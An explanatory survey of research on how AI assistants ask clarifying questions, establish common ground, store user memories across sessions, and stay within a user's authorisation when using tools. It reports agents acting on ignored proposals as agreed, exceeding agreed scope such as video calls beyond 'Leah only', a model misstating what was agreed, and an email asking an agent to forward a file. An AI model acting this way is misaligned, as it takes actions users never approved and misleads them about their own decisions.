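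An assistant's questions are therefore best judged as a sequence. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives an assistant one point for identifying the right intent, then subtracts points for the length of its messages and for mistakes such as asking about something irrelevant or already clear. The assistant's regret is the difference between its score and that of a reference planner that has the list of possible intents and useful questions. The paper found that models with similar accuracy could differ considerably in how efficiently they asked and when they stopped, which a log of only the final answers would not show.

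### Asking a user with limited patience

In Drift-Bench++, the test by Zhang, Chao and colleagues in which a question can make the user reconsider, the simulated user can also run out of patience. The default user starts with 10 points of patience. A question uses 2 points, a rejected proposal uses 4, and searching or using tools uses none. When the agent has too few points left for another question or proposal, it has to submit its best answer. An agent that isn't allowed to ask questions can therefore still make three proposals, and may get a hint when the user rejects one.

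Each conversation starts with a faulty request based on the four kinds of fault in *Drift-Bench*, all of which the team also found in logs from a deployed agent. In one example, the user wants jeans for under $20 but asks only for "options that fit my budget". Two models had to identify the same fault in each request, and a program then checked that the fault had the expected effect. In the jeans example, leaving out the price raised the number of matching purchases from 14 to 25. The user's intent may then change during the conversation without the user saying so.

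The researchers compared an agent that never asked questions with seven published ways of asking and three agents of their own, all using DeepSeek V4 Pro. The best scores came from their own agents, which keep a revisable list of requirements and check proposals against it. One also learns questioning strategies from earlier tasks. The figures for WebShop, a simulated online shop, are average rewards with partial credit. The other figures are the share of tasks the agent completed.

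| | No questions | Model asks freely | Best published method | Best overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 52.5% | 54.8% | 56.0% | 58.0% |
| Retail service | 49.9% | 67.6% | 70.2% | 71.6% |
| Airline service | 46.6% | 55.3% | 59.0% | 59.5% |

Asking helped much more in the retail and airline tasks, where agents change orders and bookings, than in WebShop. This fits the idea of value of information, because a WebShop purchase that meets only some of the requirements still earns part of the reward, so there is less to gain by asking. The three settings also differ in other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive.

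The choice of method mattered less than being able to ask at all. Letting the model ask whatever it liked produced about four fifths of the best improvement in retail and two thirds in airline. The airline scores varied by several points between runs, too much to rank the better methods. Calibrate-Then-Act, which explicitly weighs the cost of asking against the risk of guessing, did slightly worse than free questioning in the shop and in retail, and slightly better in airline. Zhang, Chao and colleagues did not test REVOIR or the method of Dong and colleagues. Still, the result suggests that weighing costs and benefits helps only if the estimates are good.

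One method, Belief Graph, scored 45.6 per cent in WebShop, seven points below the agent that never asked. Only 29 per cent of its questions were about something the user still had to reveal, the lowest share of any method. It uncovered all the hidden requirements in 14 per cent of the relevant tasks, compared with 34 per cent for free questioning. It seems to have used up the user's patience on questions that revealed little, leaving less for proposals. Belief Graph was designed for generating images and did better than not asking in the other two settings, so it may be poorly suited to online shopping.

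Even agents that were good at asking questions often guessed what the user wanted. In WebShop, the best published method earned about half of its reward on tasks where it never uncovered everything the user had left out. A high score therefore doesn't show that an agent's questions worked.

### How people respond to being asked

The users in Drift-Bench++ reject every wrong proposal because a program checks each one against the correct answer, but people are less reliable. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how clarifying questions affect the way people check an answer. They recruited 180 people online and gave each three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. The assistant asked half the participants two questions before each answer and answered the other half straight away.

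Each decision had three parts, and each part had a fixed requirement and an open preference. For example, the lock had to be in place within a week, but the participant could choose whether to install it personally. The researchers prepared all the answers in advance. Each participant saw three answers. One met every requirement, and the other two each broke one requirement. A faulty answer about the lock might respect the participant's wish to install it but give a delivery time of two weeks.

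| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty answers where the participant named the fault | 38% | 30% |
| "The assistant understood" what mattered to me, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

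The difference in how often people named the fault could be due to chance. The other differences in the table were statistically significant. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the assistant or how useful they rated its answers.

The questions helped the assistant match its answers to participants' preferences. It used their replies to choose between prepared paragraphs, whereas without questions it chose at random. Requests for changes based on personal preference fell from 19 to 11 per cent, so participants had some reason to feel understood. But the researchers had fixed the number of faults in the answers, so the experiment can't show whether questions would help a working assistant make fewer mistakes.

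It does show that people who had answered questions accepted more of the assistant's answers. Acceptance rose by 15 points for correct answers and 13 for faulty ones, so participants were about as good at telling them apart as before. Part of the rise may be reasonable, since the answers suited them better. Still, if these proportions held elsewhere, an assistant's questions would have to reduce its rate of faulty answers by a quarter just to keep the number of accepted faulty answers the same.

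Participants were more likely to miss faults in the parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60 per cent of answers with a fault in one of those parts, compared with 43 per cent when the fault was elsewhere. They named the fault 23 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent when it was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that once the assistant has asked a question and the user has answered it, that part of the task feels settled. Alternatively, people may read a paragraph less critically when it follows their own choice, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Participants might also have checked more carefully if they'd had to live with the results.

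These results weaken the case for acting first and letting the user correct mistakes. In the earlier example, acting was worth 8.2 because a wrong guess was still worth 4, which assumes that the user always notices it. Suppose the user notices with probability d, and a wrong guess that goes unnoticed costs 20. Acting is then worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (4d − 20(1 − d)) = 1 + 7.2d

For this to exceed the 8 from asking, the user must catch at least 97 per cent of wrong guesses. A misread request may be easier to spot than a missed deadline in a 200-word answer. But even the participants who spent longer reading accepted 39 per cent of the faulty answers unchanged.

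## Confirming what user and assistant have agreed

A user who doesn't correct an answer may agree with it or may have missed a mistake in it. The assistant can't tell which, and may act as though the user had approved. A belief over intents doesn't represent agreement, because it covers only what the user wants. The user might want what the assistant has guessed and still not know that the assistant is about to do it.

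### From matching beliefs to common ground

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes two people, Ken and Maggy, who each expect to meet at the British Museum at noon. Matching expectations alone don't amount to a shared belief. Each must also believe that they both expect the meeting, and that they both believe this. Similarly, an assistant may correctly guess that the user wants dinner at seven, but if the user doesn't know that the assistant has settled on seven, the user may still book a table themselves.

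*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) explains how people get from separate beliefs to common ground, a process called grounding. In every contribution to a conversation, one person first presents something, and the other then accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. In a recorded example, Alan asks whether Barbara and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he confirms, and she answers no. Although Alan utters the question at the start, he succeeds in asking it only when she begins to answer. They stop checking when both believe that she has understood well enough for their current purposes.

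Evidence of understanding can be an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", a next remark that fits, or continued attention. Clark and Brennan reject the view, which they attribute to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker among others, that speakers assume they have been understood unless they notice a problem. People who did that would often accept things with little justification.

"Acceptance" in this account means accepting that one has understood. Someone who replies "no, I'd rather not" to a proposal has understood it and turned it down. Agreement therefore requires first understanding a proposal and then consenting to it, and evidence of understanding is easy to mistake for evidence of consent.

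Stalnaker (2002) gives common ground a formal definition. A proposition belongs to it if everyone in the conversation accepts the proposition, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, and so on without end. To accept something here is to treat it as true for the purposes of the conversation, so the definition can apply to a program whether or not the program believes anything. Stephenson (2009) separates the common ground, which is a set of propositions, from the context set, which is the set of possible situations compatible with all of them. When the two parties accept a new proposition p, the context set C shrinks to

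C′ = C ∩ p

Suppose the district could be Brooklyn or Manhattan and the party could be four or six people. Agreeing on Brooklyn reduces the four possibilities to two. If the assistant then becomes 95 per cent sure that the party is four people, its belief changes, but the context set still contains both sizes.

In practice each party has its own version of the context set. Stalnaker calls a context defective when the versions differ. The parties tend to correct a defective context as the differences show up in conversation, but only if someone notices them.

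### How silence becomes consent

In this example the user is planning dinner for six but hasn't said so.

| Turn | What happens | Party size in the user's mind | Party size in the assistant's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks for a vegan restaurant in Brooklyn on Friday | six | open |
| 2 | The assistant suggests two places and adds that it will book for four | six | four, proposed |
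| 3 | The user asks whether the first place has a garden | six | four, accepted |
| 4 | The assistant says yes, and that it has booked a garden table for four "as agreed" | six | four, agreed |

The mistake happens at turn 3. The question about the garden is good evidence that the user read the suggestions, but not that they agreed to the party size, which they may have skimmed past. After turn 4, the user has to dispute both the number and the claim that they agreed to it.

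Users usually respond when they run into trouble. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, found that users took active steps in 78.7 per cent of the conversations that contained friction. But they may not notice a wrong number at the end of a helpful reply until the guests arrive.

Silence is some evidence of agreement, and Bayes' rule gives an idea of how much. Take the acceptance rates that Zheng and colleagues found without clarifying questions, 61 per cent for correct answers and 39 per cent for faulty ones. If an assistant was 70 per cent sure of its answer, the user's acceptance should raise its belief only to

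0.7 × 0.61 / (0.7 × 0.61 + 0.3 × 0.39) = 0.78

The participants had to decide what to do with each answer, so silence about a passing remark probably means even less.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell silence from agreement. In one of its 160 scenarios, the assistant accepts an invitation for the user and says it will accept every future invitation when the calendar is free. In one version, the user tells it to make that the default. In another, the user ignores the proposal and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. Months later, a colleague invites the user to birthday drinks. The assistant should accept the invitation in the first version and ask the user in the second.

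Even with the full conversation history, four small models handled both versions correctly in only 3 to 14 per cent of pairs. A model could fail by acting without approval or by asking again about something the user had approved. A clearer result is that the agents were 23 to 44 percentage points more likely to take an action when they had proposed it and got no answer than when they had not proposed it.

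Reasoning alone helped little. DeepSeek-Flash scored 7 per cent with reasoning switched on when it received only the proposals. Its score rose to 73 per cent when it also received a label showing whether the user had accepted each one, so it could use that information fairly well when given it.

An assistant's silence about a false assumption can mislead the user in the same way. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, give the example of Peter, who asks Mary how old the king of France is. If she answers "65", Peter will conclude that she also believes France has a king. In their tests, they asked Llama 3 8B whether voters resented a German party's opposition to permanent border controls. The party supports such controls, but the model replied that many voters had been angry.

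### A record of who accepted what

Common ground adds two things to an assistant's estimate of what a user intends: each party's view of what the other has accepted, and a record of who committed to what. Neither follows from the assistant assigning an intent a high probability. Chen and colleagues point out that a user's dislike of sales pitches does not authorise an assistant to decline them. A user may also agree to an arrangement without generally preferring it.

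Their remedy, the Grounding Layer, keeps a ledger of each arrangement. For the dinner, it might look like this after turn 3:

| Item | Proposed by | Status | Applies to | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan, Brooklyn, Friday | user | acted on by the assistant | this dinner | the user's first message |
| Party of four | assistant | unanswered | this dinner | none |

The system also consults the original dialogue and applies fixed rules before any consequential action. With the full history available, it raised the share of pairs handled correctly from 6 to 56 per cent for DeepSeek-Flash and from 13 to 49 per cent for Qwen3.8-Flash. Some of the gain comes from these checks rather than the ledger. Adding the ledger to a system that already had the rules and the dialogue clearly helped DeepSeek but made no significant difference for Qwen. Both models still got about half the pairs wrong.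 The approach also depends on the record surviving storage between sessions, which is a separate problem.

The scope column matters too. When a user agreed to video "for calls with Leah only", three of the four models also set up a video call with someone else.

### How often models and people check

Early chat models did little grounding. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) had GPT-3.5 stand in for one speaker in recorded human conversations. The model asked 64.3 per cent fewer follow-up questions than people did and gave 83.4 per cent fewer acknowledgements. In the conversations about emotional support and persuasion, it never asked for clarification.

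*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) later found, in logs of real use, that assistants acknowledged too much rather than too little, and still rarely asked for clarification. Users were repairing misunderstandings in 18 per cent of their turns, compared with 3 per cent in a collection of conversations between people. An assistant can easily say "Got it" and then give a wrong answer, so counting acknowledgements is a poor way to measure understanding. If the assistant repeats the detail or visibly acts on it, the user can check whether it understood.

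In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work*, Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl (2025) had 331 people write a marketing campaign with help from GPT-4o. For one group, the assistant had a profile of the user based on psychological tests and an interview. In that group, users tried to correct the conversation in 8.9 per cent of their turns, and the assistant did so in 1.5 per cent of its turns. These "corrective acts" include disagreement and changes of topic, so the figures overstate how often either side tried to repair a misunderstanding.

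The imbalance did not obviously harm the work. An assistant with no profile performed more corrective acts, mainly by asking more clarifying questions, yet a language model rated its users' campaigns lower. When 200 human experts compared a sample of the campaigns, the difference was not significant.

In a third group, the assistant had another participant's profile. About 90 per cent of people in both profile groups thought the assistant was tailored to them, compared with 72 per cent of those whose assistant had no profile. The profiles were fairly similar, so another person's may have partly fitted. Even so, a user's feeling of being understood is weak evidence of common ground.

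In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) used a task that partners can hardly complete without grounding. One partner sees a pattern of four tiles and tells the other which tiles to pick from a set of 24, many of them similar. Forty people did this with GPT-4.1, in either role. In half the pairs, the instructing partner could also see the other's progress, and those pairs completed more patterns correctly.

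People who lose such a shared view usually make up for it by asking and correcting more. In this study, clarification and repair became less common instead, and most replies accepted the last message. When one participant asked "is that right?", the model replied that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next tile. Poelitz and colleagues tested one model, now well behind the best, with ten people in each combination of role and view. Their results show how a conversation can look smooth because neither side is checking, but don't establish how common this is with current assistants.

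### When the restatement is wrong

Restating an agreement helps only if the restatement is accurate. Bensen (2026), in *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue*, describes cases where a model misreports the conversation and continues from its own version. During a long coding session, Bensen said they would return to a framework and unify it later, but that the priority that day was to escape a frustrating loop. The model called this the right decision and offered a plan with "no 'later we'll unify'". Bensen reads this as turning a postponed commitment into a rejected one. In another session, Bensen asked whether "we" were sneaking the wrong material into a methods section, and the model answered that "you've been sneaking" it in, which attributed a joint decision to the user alone.

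A model's mistake about what was agreed is harder to repair than an ordinary misunderstanding because the model presents its version as already settled. If the user doesn't object, they seem to have agreed to it earlier in the conversation. The original words are still in the transcript, but few people go back to compare.

The evidence is thin, since both cases come from Bensen's own sessions and nobody else coded the results. Models from ten families failed to identify the reversal in the coding example without help, which Bensen takes as a sign that it is hard to detect. The example may also be less clearly a reversal than Bensen thinks, because a plan for today can leave out later work without cancelling it.

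### What to restate and when to ask for a yes

How much confirmation a detail needs depends on who supplied it and how serious a mistake would be. Brennan illustrates the second point in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* with two people arranging to meet at a restaurant. If one of them will be at the bar anyway, he needs less evidence that the other has understood. The table applies both considerations to an assistant.

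| What needs settling | What the assistant should do | When it can proceed |
|---|---|---|
| A detail from the user, in work that is easy to redo | use it visibly in the result | at once |
| A detail from the user that must be exact, such as a date or an amount | repeat it word for word | after an acknowledgement |
| The assistant's own assumption, easy to change | state it as an assumption | at once, but the record still lists it as assumed |
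| The assistant's own assumption, costly if wrong | ask about it by name | after an explicit yes |
| A standing arrangement for the future | state what it would cover | after an explicit yes, within any limits the user sets |

The third row is open to dispute. When Chen and colleagues asked people to judge what an agent should do, most disagreements were about whether it may act on an unconfirmed assumption if it says it is doing so.

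People already use the method in the second row for exact details. In the calls to British directory enquiries that Clark and Brennan discuss, customers repeated the telephone number back more than 70 per cent of the time, and operators split long numbers into groups. An assistant should likewise keep to the user's own words where it can, because every paraphrase could change the meaning. After a revision, it should restate the new value and anything else that changes as a result.

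Before booking the dinner, the assistant could write: "You want a vegan dinner in Brooklyn on Friday. You haven't told me how many people, so I've assumed four. Shall I book?" This makes the assumption hard to miss and confirms all four details with one question instead of four.

People don't check everything with each other either. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites a study of British conversations in which about 3.5 per cent of turns led to a request for clarification. Clark and Brennan's explanation is that speakers try to minimise their joint effort, and typing an acknowledgement takes more effort than nodding. In real chat logs that Chen and colleagues analysed, users implicitly accepted 41.3 per cent of assistants' proposals and did not respond at all to 24.3 per cent. Demanding an explicit yes every time would annoy users who had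 already accepted implicitly, but treating every continuation as a yes would misread those who had not responded to the proposal. A list of current details beside the conversation, with assumptions marked, would give users something like the shared view in the puzzle without adding any turns, provided they look at it.

Too many requests for confirmation can also make the answers uninformative. An explicit yes gives the assistant evidence of what the user wants and puts the user's agreement on record. But if a user habitually approves everything, a yes is equally likely whether the details are right or wrong, so by Bayes' rule it gives the assistant no reason to change its belief. The agreement still goes on record, and the user may be blamed for approving a mistake, such as a restaurant booking for four when six people are coming.

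## Carrying intent from one session to the next

A language model keeps nothing from a conversation after it ends, so whatever the user said or agreed to is lost unless another part of the assistant has stored it. Many assistants now have such a memory, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the system extracts short statements about the user from past conversations and places them in the instructions that the model reads before each new conversation. Systems with a larger store search it and retrieve only the entries that seem relevant.

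### One allergy through four stages

In an example from *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026), a user asks an assistant to polish an email that mentions frequent sneezing and suggests meeting at a tea house instead of the park. In a later session, the user asks where to have a spring picnic and what to pack. The table follows the user's pollen allergy from the first request to the second and gives illustrative failures.

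| Stage | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | The system infers the allergy and writes it down | It records only that the user wanted a better email |
| Store | It keeps the entry while it is true | The allergy clears up and the entry stays |
| Retrieve | The picnic request brings up the allergy | The search finds entries about parks and sandwiches |
| Use | The model suggests a place with little pollen | The model has the entry and suggests a flower meadow |

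The allergy is private intent, since no model could work it out from a request for a picnic spot. Peng proved that a model without memory cannot infer such information, but the theorem no longer applies once the allergy is stored in memory. Feng, Ma and Chersoni measured the difference that access to a user's history makes, using 1,000 questions about simulated users, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" Without any history, four models answered fewer than 3 per cent correctly. When the user had stated the preference outright and the whole history was in the context, Gemini 3.1 Flash answered 99.5 per cent correctly.

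The inequality behind Peng's theorem also limits what memory can do. Let v be the allergy, H the past conversations, S the store, and R the entries that the system retrieves for the prompt P. Then

I(v; R | P) ≤ I(v; S | P) ≤ I(v; H | P)

Each stage can lose information about the allergy but cannot add any. If the system failed to extract the allergy from the email, searching the store will not find it.

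Scores depend heavily on how the user mentions a preference. Gemini's score fell from 99.5 to 80.9 per cent when it had to infer the preference from a conversation on a related topic, and to 56.1 per cent when the preference came up in passing during another task, as in the email. Mem0, a memory system that extracts individual facts, scored 97.7, 52.3 and 30.9 per cent in the same three cases with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Passing mentions were hardest, probably because the conversation was about something else and the detail didn't look worth keeping. This is a problem for real assistants because people often use them for tasks like editing emails.

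The inequality covers only missing information. A memory entry can also be false or irrelevant, and the assistant may then do worse than it would with no memory.

### Entries that have gone out of date

Users who change their mind during a conversation often say so. Their circumstances also change between sessions, and the assistant may get only indirect evidence of this. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The user never says they have stopped cycling, but the assistant should not plan this week's commute around a bike.

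The researchers built 400 cases of this kind and placed each pair of statements among up to 150,000 tokens of conversation. In half the cases, both statements concern the same fact, such as where the user lives. In the other half, as with the broken leg, a change in one fact affects another. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, responded correctly 55.2 per cent of the time, but its score depended heavily on how the question was asked.

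| Type of question | Example | Same fact | Knock-on effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the old fact | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Assumes the old fact | Since I ride every day, how should I maintain my bike? | 30% | 14% |
| Depends on the current fact | How should I get to work this week? | 71% | 55% |

A model that can correctly say a user has given up a habit may still write a plan that assumes the habit continues. Better retrieval would not be enough to prevent this. LightMem, a memory system, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5 per cent of the questions that assumed the old fact, but the answers to those questions were still wrong 99 per cent of the time. Part of the problem arises when the system saves new information. When LightMem found an old entry affected by new evidence, it classified the entry as needing an update in only 3.3 per cent of cases.

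Chao and colleagues therefore built CUPMem, a system that decides, when it writes to memory, whether each affected entry should stay, become stale, be replaced by a new value or be marked unknown. It raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent. Most of that gain came from the first two types of question. On the third, the closest to ordinary use, GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem scored 32 and 43 per cent, well below Gemini's scores without CUPMem.

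Some of the expected answers are debatable. In one case, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot in dry heat, and the expected answer is that they no longer live there. They might be on holiday, so it would be better to ask. Similarly, a broken leg heals, so the cycling habit is only paused, just as an instruction to skip the table "this once" is temporary.

Outdated entries become a bigger problem as the store grows. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, measure this with a score that subtracts a penalty for obsolete information:

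score = max(0, p − λo)

Here p is the share of required details that the answer includes, o is the share of obsolete details that it wrongly includes, and λ is the share of all checked details that are obsolete. For example, an answer that should include four current details and omit one obsolete detail, but includes all five, scores 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, whereas a test of recall alone would give it full marks.

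Out of a possible 300 points, six memory systems lost an average of 18.2 to the penalty for using obsolete details after a simulated week of conversations, and 29.5 after a simulated quarter. Their pre-penalty scores fell from about 147 to 103, so the share lost to the penalty rose from 12 to 29 per cent. The simulated users had nearly 2,000 sessions in the quarter, and the memories stored about most people would take much longer to reach that state. The researchers examined 25 faulty recommendations by hand and found that 16 relied on an outdated preference. The assistant suggested a historical biography to one user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction.

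### Entries applied where they do not belong

A memory entry can be true but irrelevant to the request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help them sleep. The search retrieves the preference because it and the request both concern audio, and the model recommends fast tracks.

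Feng, Gan and colleagues showed people and four models a request with one stored preference, and asked whether the preference should determine the answer, contribute to it or be ignored. When the preference should be ignored, people chose correctly 86 per cent of the time and the models 6 to 38 per cent. GPT-5 was right 12 per cent of the time in these cases, but 82 per cent when the preference should determine the answer. The results from these four models don't establish the researchers' conclusion that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. GPT-5 scored below GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored lowest.

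Their remedy treats the wording of the request as evidence about whether the memory matters:

P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory)

Suppose, for illustration, that the stored preference alone makes the assistant 60 per cent sure that the user wants something rhythmic. Someone who wanted that at bedtime would probably say so. A plain request for "something to help me sleep" might therefore have a probability of only 0.05 from such a user, and 0.5 from one who wants ordinary sleep audio. The belief in rhythmic audio falls to

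0.6 × 0.05 / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.13

The researchers had a language model rank the possible intents in roughly this way. On a set of failures from a commercial assistant, this method handled every stored preference correctly in 73 per cent of cases, compared with 48 per cent for the plain model.

The same reasoning could go wrong with the allergy. A user who thinks the assistant already knows about the allergy has no reason to mention it again, so leaving it out of a request for a picnic spot is no evidence that it's irrelevant. To interpret the omission, the assistant needs some idea of what the user expects it to remember, which is a question about their common ground.

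Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on two kinds of memory misuse. In the first, a memory from an unrelated part of the user's life distorts the answer, and the median failure rate was 53 per cent. In the second, a stored belief leads the model to agree with the user when it should have answered neutrally, and the median was 97 per cent. The researchers searched for combinations of memories and requests that made models fail, and counted a failure if any of three replies went wrong, so these rates are not estimates of how often assistants fail in everyday use.

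The same study shows that it is hard to fix the problem by retrieving fewer memories. In one experiment, the system passed on only memories whose similarity to the request was above a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 60 per cent reduced the first kind of failure from 50 per cent to zero and the second from 88 to 14 per cent. But the failure rate on requests that needed a memory rose from 20 to 97 per cent.

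### Entries recalled but not used

Feng, Ma and Chersoni looked for the opposite failure, in which a system recalls a preference but doesn't act on it. They gave 16 systems two tests for each preference, in separate sessions. One asked about the preference directly, and the other set a task that the preference should affect, such as planning a picnic. Even the best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, acted on only about two thirds of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3 per cent when it had the full history and 54.6 per cent with Mem0, which suggests that a short list of facts is easier to act on than a long transcript. Systems were least likely to act on preferences related to health.

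To find out why, the researchers took 722 cases in which the system with Mem0 had recalled a preference but not acted on it. They first gave the model the original conversation, which fixed 31 per cent of the cases, so the search had failed in those. They then gave it the preference in plain words, which fixed another 53 per cent. In the remaining 16 per cent, the model didn't take the preference into account even when given a sentence such as "This user has a pollen allergy".

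The search could fail for a preference the system had just recalled because a request for a picnic spot doesn't resemble an entry about allergies the way a question about allergies does. When the user had originally stated the preference outright, failed searches caused nearly half of these errors.

The test may be somewhat too strict. An answer passes only if it reflects the preference better than the same model's answer without memory. If the model without memory happens to suggest a suitable picnic spot, an equally suitable suggestion made with memory could count as a failure. The test also assumes that the preference should affect the answer, which is reasonable for an allergy but less so for a taste in music.

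Users are divided on how much they want an assistant to use what it knows about them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 87 people compare pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT requests, one written with their memories and one without. With ordinary instructions to the model, they preferred the answer with memories 38.7 per cent of the time and the one without 41.9 per cent. With instructions to use memories wherever possible, the figures were 34.6 and 49.3 per cent. The study used only pairs in which the memories made a substantial difference, so the results don't describe all requests. On pairs where users had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memories 45 per cent of the time, while a language model acting as judge chose it 67 per cent of the time. A developer who relied on such a judge would tend to build an assistant that uses memories more than its users like.

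### How a proposal becomes an instruction

A memory system can also record what the assistant proposed without recording whether the user agreed. Chen and colleagues compared how proposals are stored when users accept them and when users ignore them. In one case, the assistant suggests choosing audiobooks read by their authors over those read by celebrities. The user ignores the suggestion and asks when their passport expires. A memory system called LangMem then records that the user "prefers author-narrated audiobooks". When the user later wants to buy another audiobook, all four models follow this supposed preference without checking, and one tells the user that their preference is the reason.

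The researchers also examined the stores of two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, each with two different models. The agents kept 22 to 65 per cent of ignored proposals, and recorded 86 to 100 per cent of those as confirmed information or as facts about the user. Each combination of agent and model therefore recorded between about a fifth and two thirds of all ignored proposals this way.

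Switching on Hermes's memory made Qwen3.8-Flash 24 percentage points less likely to ask again about something the user had accepted, but 14 points more likely to act on something the user had ignored. A developer who counted only needless questions would miss the second effect.

The memory systems lost the user's response at different stages. LangMem most often lost it when writing the memory entry. A-Mem stored it in a usable form for 94 per cent of the pairs but retrieved it for none of them. A-Mem searches for entries that resemble the request, and a reply such as "Perfect, make that the default" doesn't mention the invitations it refers to. With MemOS, nearly half of the errors occurred after the model had received the evidence it needed.

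Ordinary memory tests don't reveal this problem. With Qwen3.8-Flash, MemOS scored 75 per cent on an existing test of updated facts, but correctly handled only 11 per cent of the pairs of accepted and ignored proposals. Storing more can make the problem worse. When the researchers added the text of the assistant's proposals to Mem0's entries, the same model acted on 53 per cent of ignored proposals, up from 26 per cent. Labelling each proposal as accepted or not brought the figure down to 29 per cent, which was no better than storing neither the text nor the label.

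Implicit acceptance is harder to record. In a smaller experiment, LangMem turned 84 per cent of the explicitly accepted proposals it kept into general preferences, 79 per cent of the implicitly accepted ones and 77 per cent of the ignored ones, so the user's response made almost no difference. For Mem0, the figures were 83, 22 and 10 per cent. A memory system can therefore distinguish the three cases, but Mem0's lower rate for implicit acceptance is a drawback if the user did mean the arrangement to last.

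The Grounding Layer, with its ledger and checks, also helped when the assistant worked from LangMem's entries instead of the full history. The share of pairs handled correctly rose from 17 to 36 per cent for DeepSeek-Flash and from 21 to 51 per cent for Qwen3.8-Flash. Unauthorised actions fell from 30 to 9 per cent for DeepSeek-Flash and from 44 to 8 per cent for Qwen3.8-Flash.

### What an entry should record

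The earlier argument about two users who send the same sentence also applies to two users whose stored entries are identical. If their histories call for different actions, the model can't tell from the entries alone which action is right. Along with its content, an entry therefore has to record anything in the user's history that would change the right action.

| What to record | Histories it separates | Evidence that recording it helps |
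|---|---|---|
| Who proposed it and whether the user agreed | The user accepted the arrangement, or changed the subject | Direct: with the text of the proposals alone, Qwen3.8-Flash handled 9% of pairs correctly, and with the user's response added, 34% |
| What has replaced it | The user still cycles to work, or has broken a leg | Indirect: CUPMem did much better overall, but it also changed how the system searches and answers |
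| The purpose or situation it covers | Video for calls with Leah, or for all calls | Mixed for arrangements, and little for ordinary preferences |
| When the user said it | Last week, or three years ago | None of these experiments isolates it |

Even the best-supported item doesn't help every model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stayed near zero with or without the user's response.

The case for recording the date is mostly logical. Without it, the system can't tell whether the broken leg came before or after the cycling. A date also lets the assistant trust older entries less, by an amount that depends on the kind of fact. If a fact has a chance h of changing each month, the probability that it has stayed the same for n months is (1 − h)ⁿ. Suppose, for illustration, that h is 0.1 per cent for an allergy and 5 per cent for a way of commuting. After a year, the allergy is 99 per cent likely to be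 unchanged and the commute 54 per cent. A single expiry period for all entries would therefore discard allergies too early or keep commutes too long.

Purpose is the hardest item to get right, and the agents in the tests often lost it. OpenJarvis, for example, kept the user's restriction for only 4 to 11 per cent of the limited arrangements it stored. DeepSeek-Flash respected such limits in 57 per cent of pairs with Chen and colleagues' ledger, up from 37 per cent with checks alone, but the ledger did not help Qwen3.8-Flash. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that assistants should consider the subject of the request when deciding which memories to use, but they did not test it as a field in the entry.

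A strict purpose label could also hide the entries that matter most. The pollen allergy came up in a request to edit an email, and an assistant that used it only for editing emails would not consider it when planning a picnic. The assistant should use a fact about the user wherever it is relevant. An arrangement, however, covers only what the user agreed to. If the user accepted video for calls with Leah, the assistant should still ask before using video for a call with their editor, even if the two calls are similar.

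## Turning a request into permission to act with tools

A user's request, like a standing arrangement, covers only what the user agreed to. An assistant can know a user's goal without knowing which means they will accept. For example, if a user asks an assistant to go through an inbox and suggest which emails to delete, the assistant would be wrong to delete them, even if it picked exactly the emails the user would have picked, because the user asked only for suggestions.

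Mistakes are also harder to correct, since the user may not find out about a deletion, a payment or a sent message until it is too late to undo. And an agent reads a lot of text that its user didn't write. If the sender of an email asks the reader to forward a file, the user may not want the agent to do it.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

A user's authorisation scope is the set of actions they have allowed for the task in hand. It is usually smaller than the set of actions the system permits, which is in turn smaller than everything the connected service can do. For the request to suggest deletions, the three sets might look like this:

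| Action | The mail service can do it | The agent's access permits it | The user authorised it for this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the emails in this inbox | yes | yes | yes |
| Archive an email | yes | yes | no |
| Delete an email | yes | yes | no |
| Send an email | yes | yes | no |
| Change the account password | yes | no | no |

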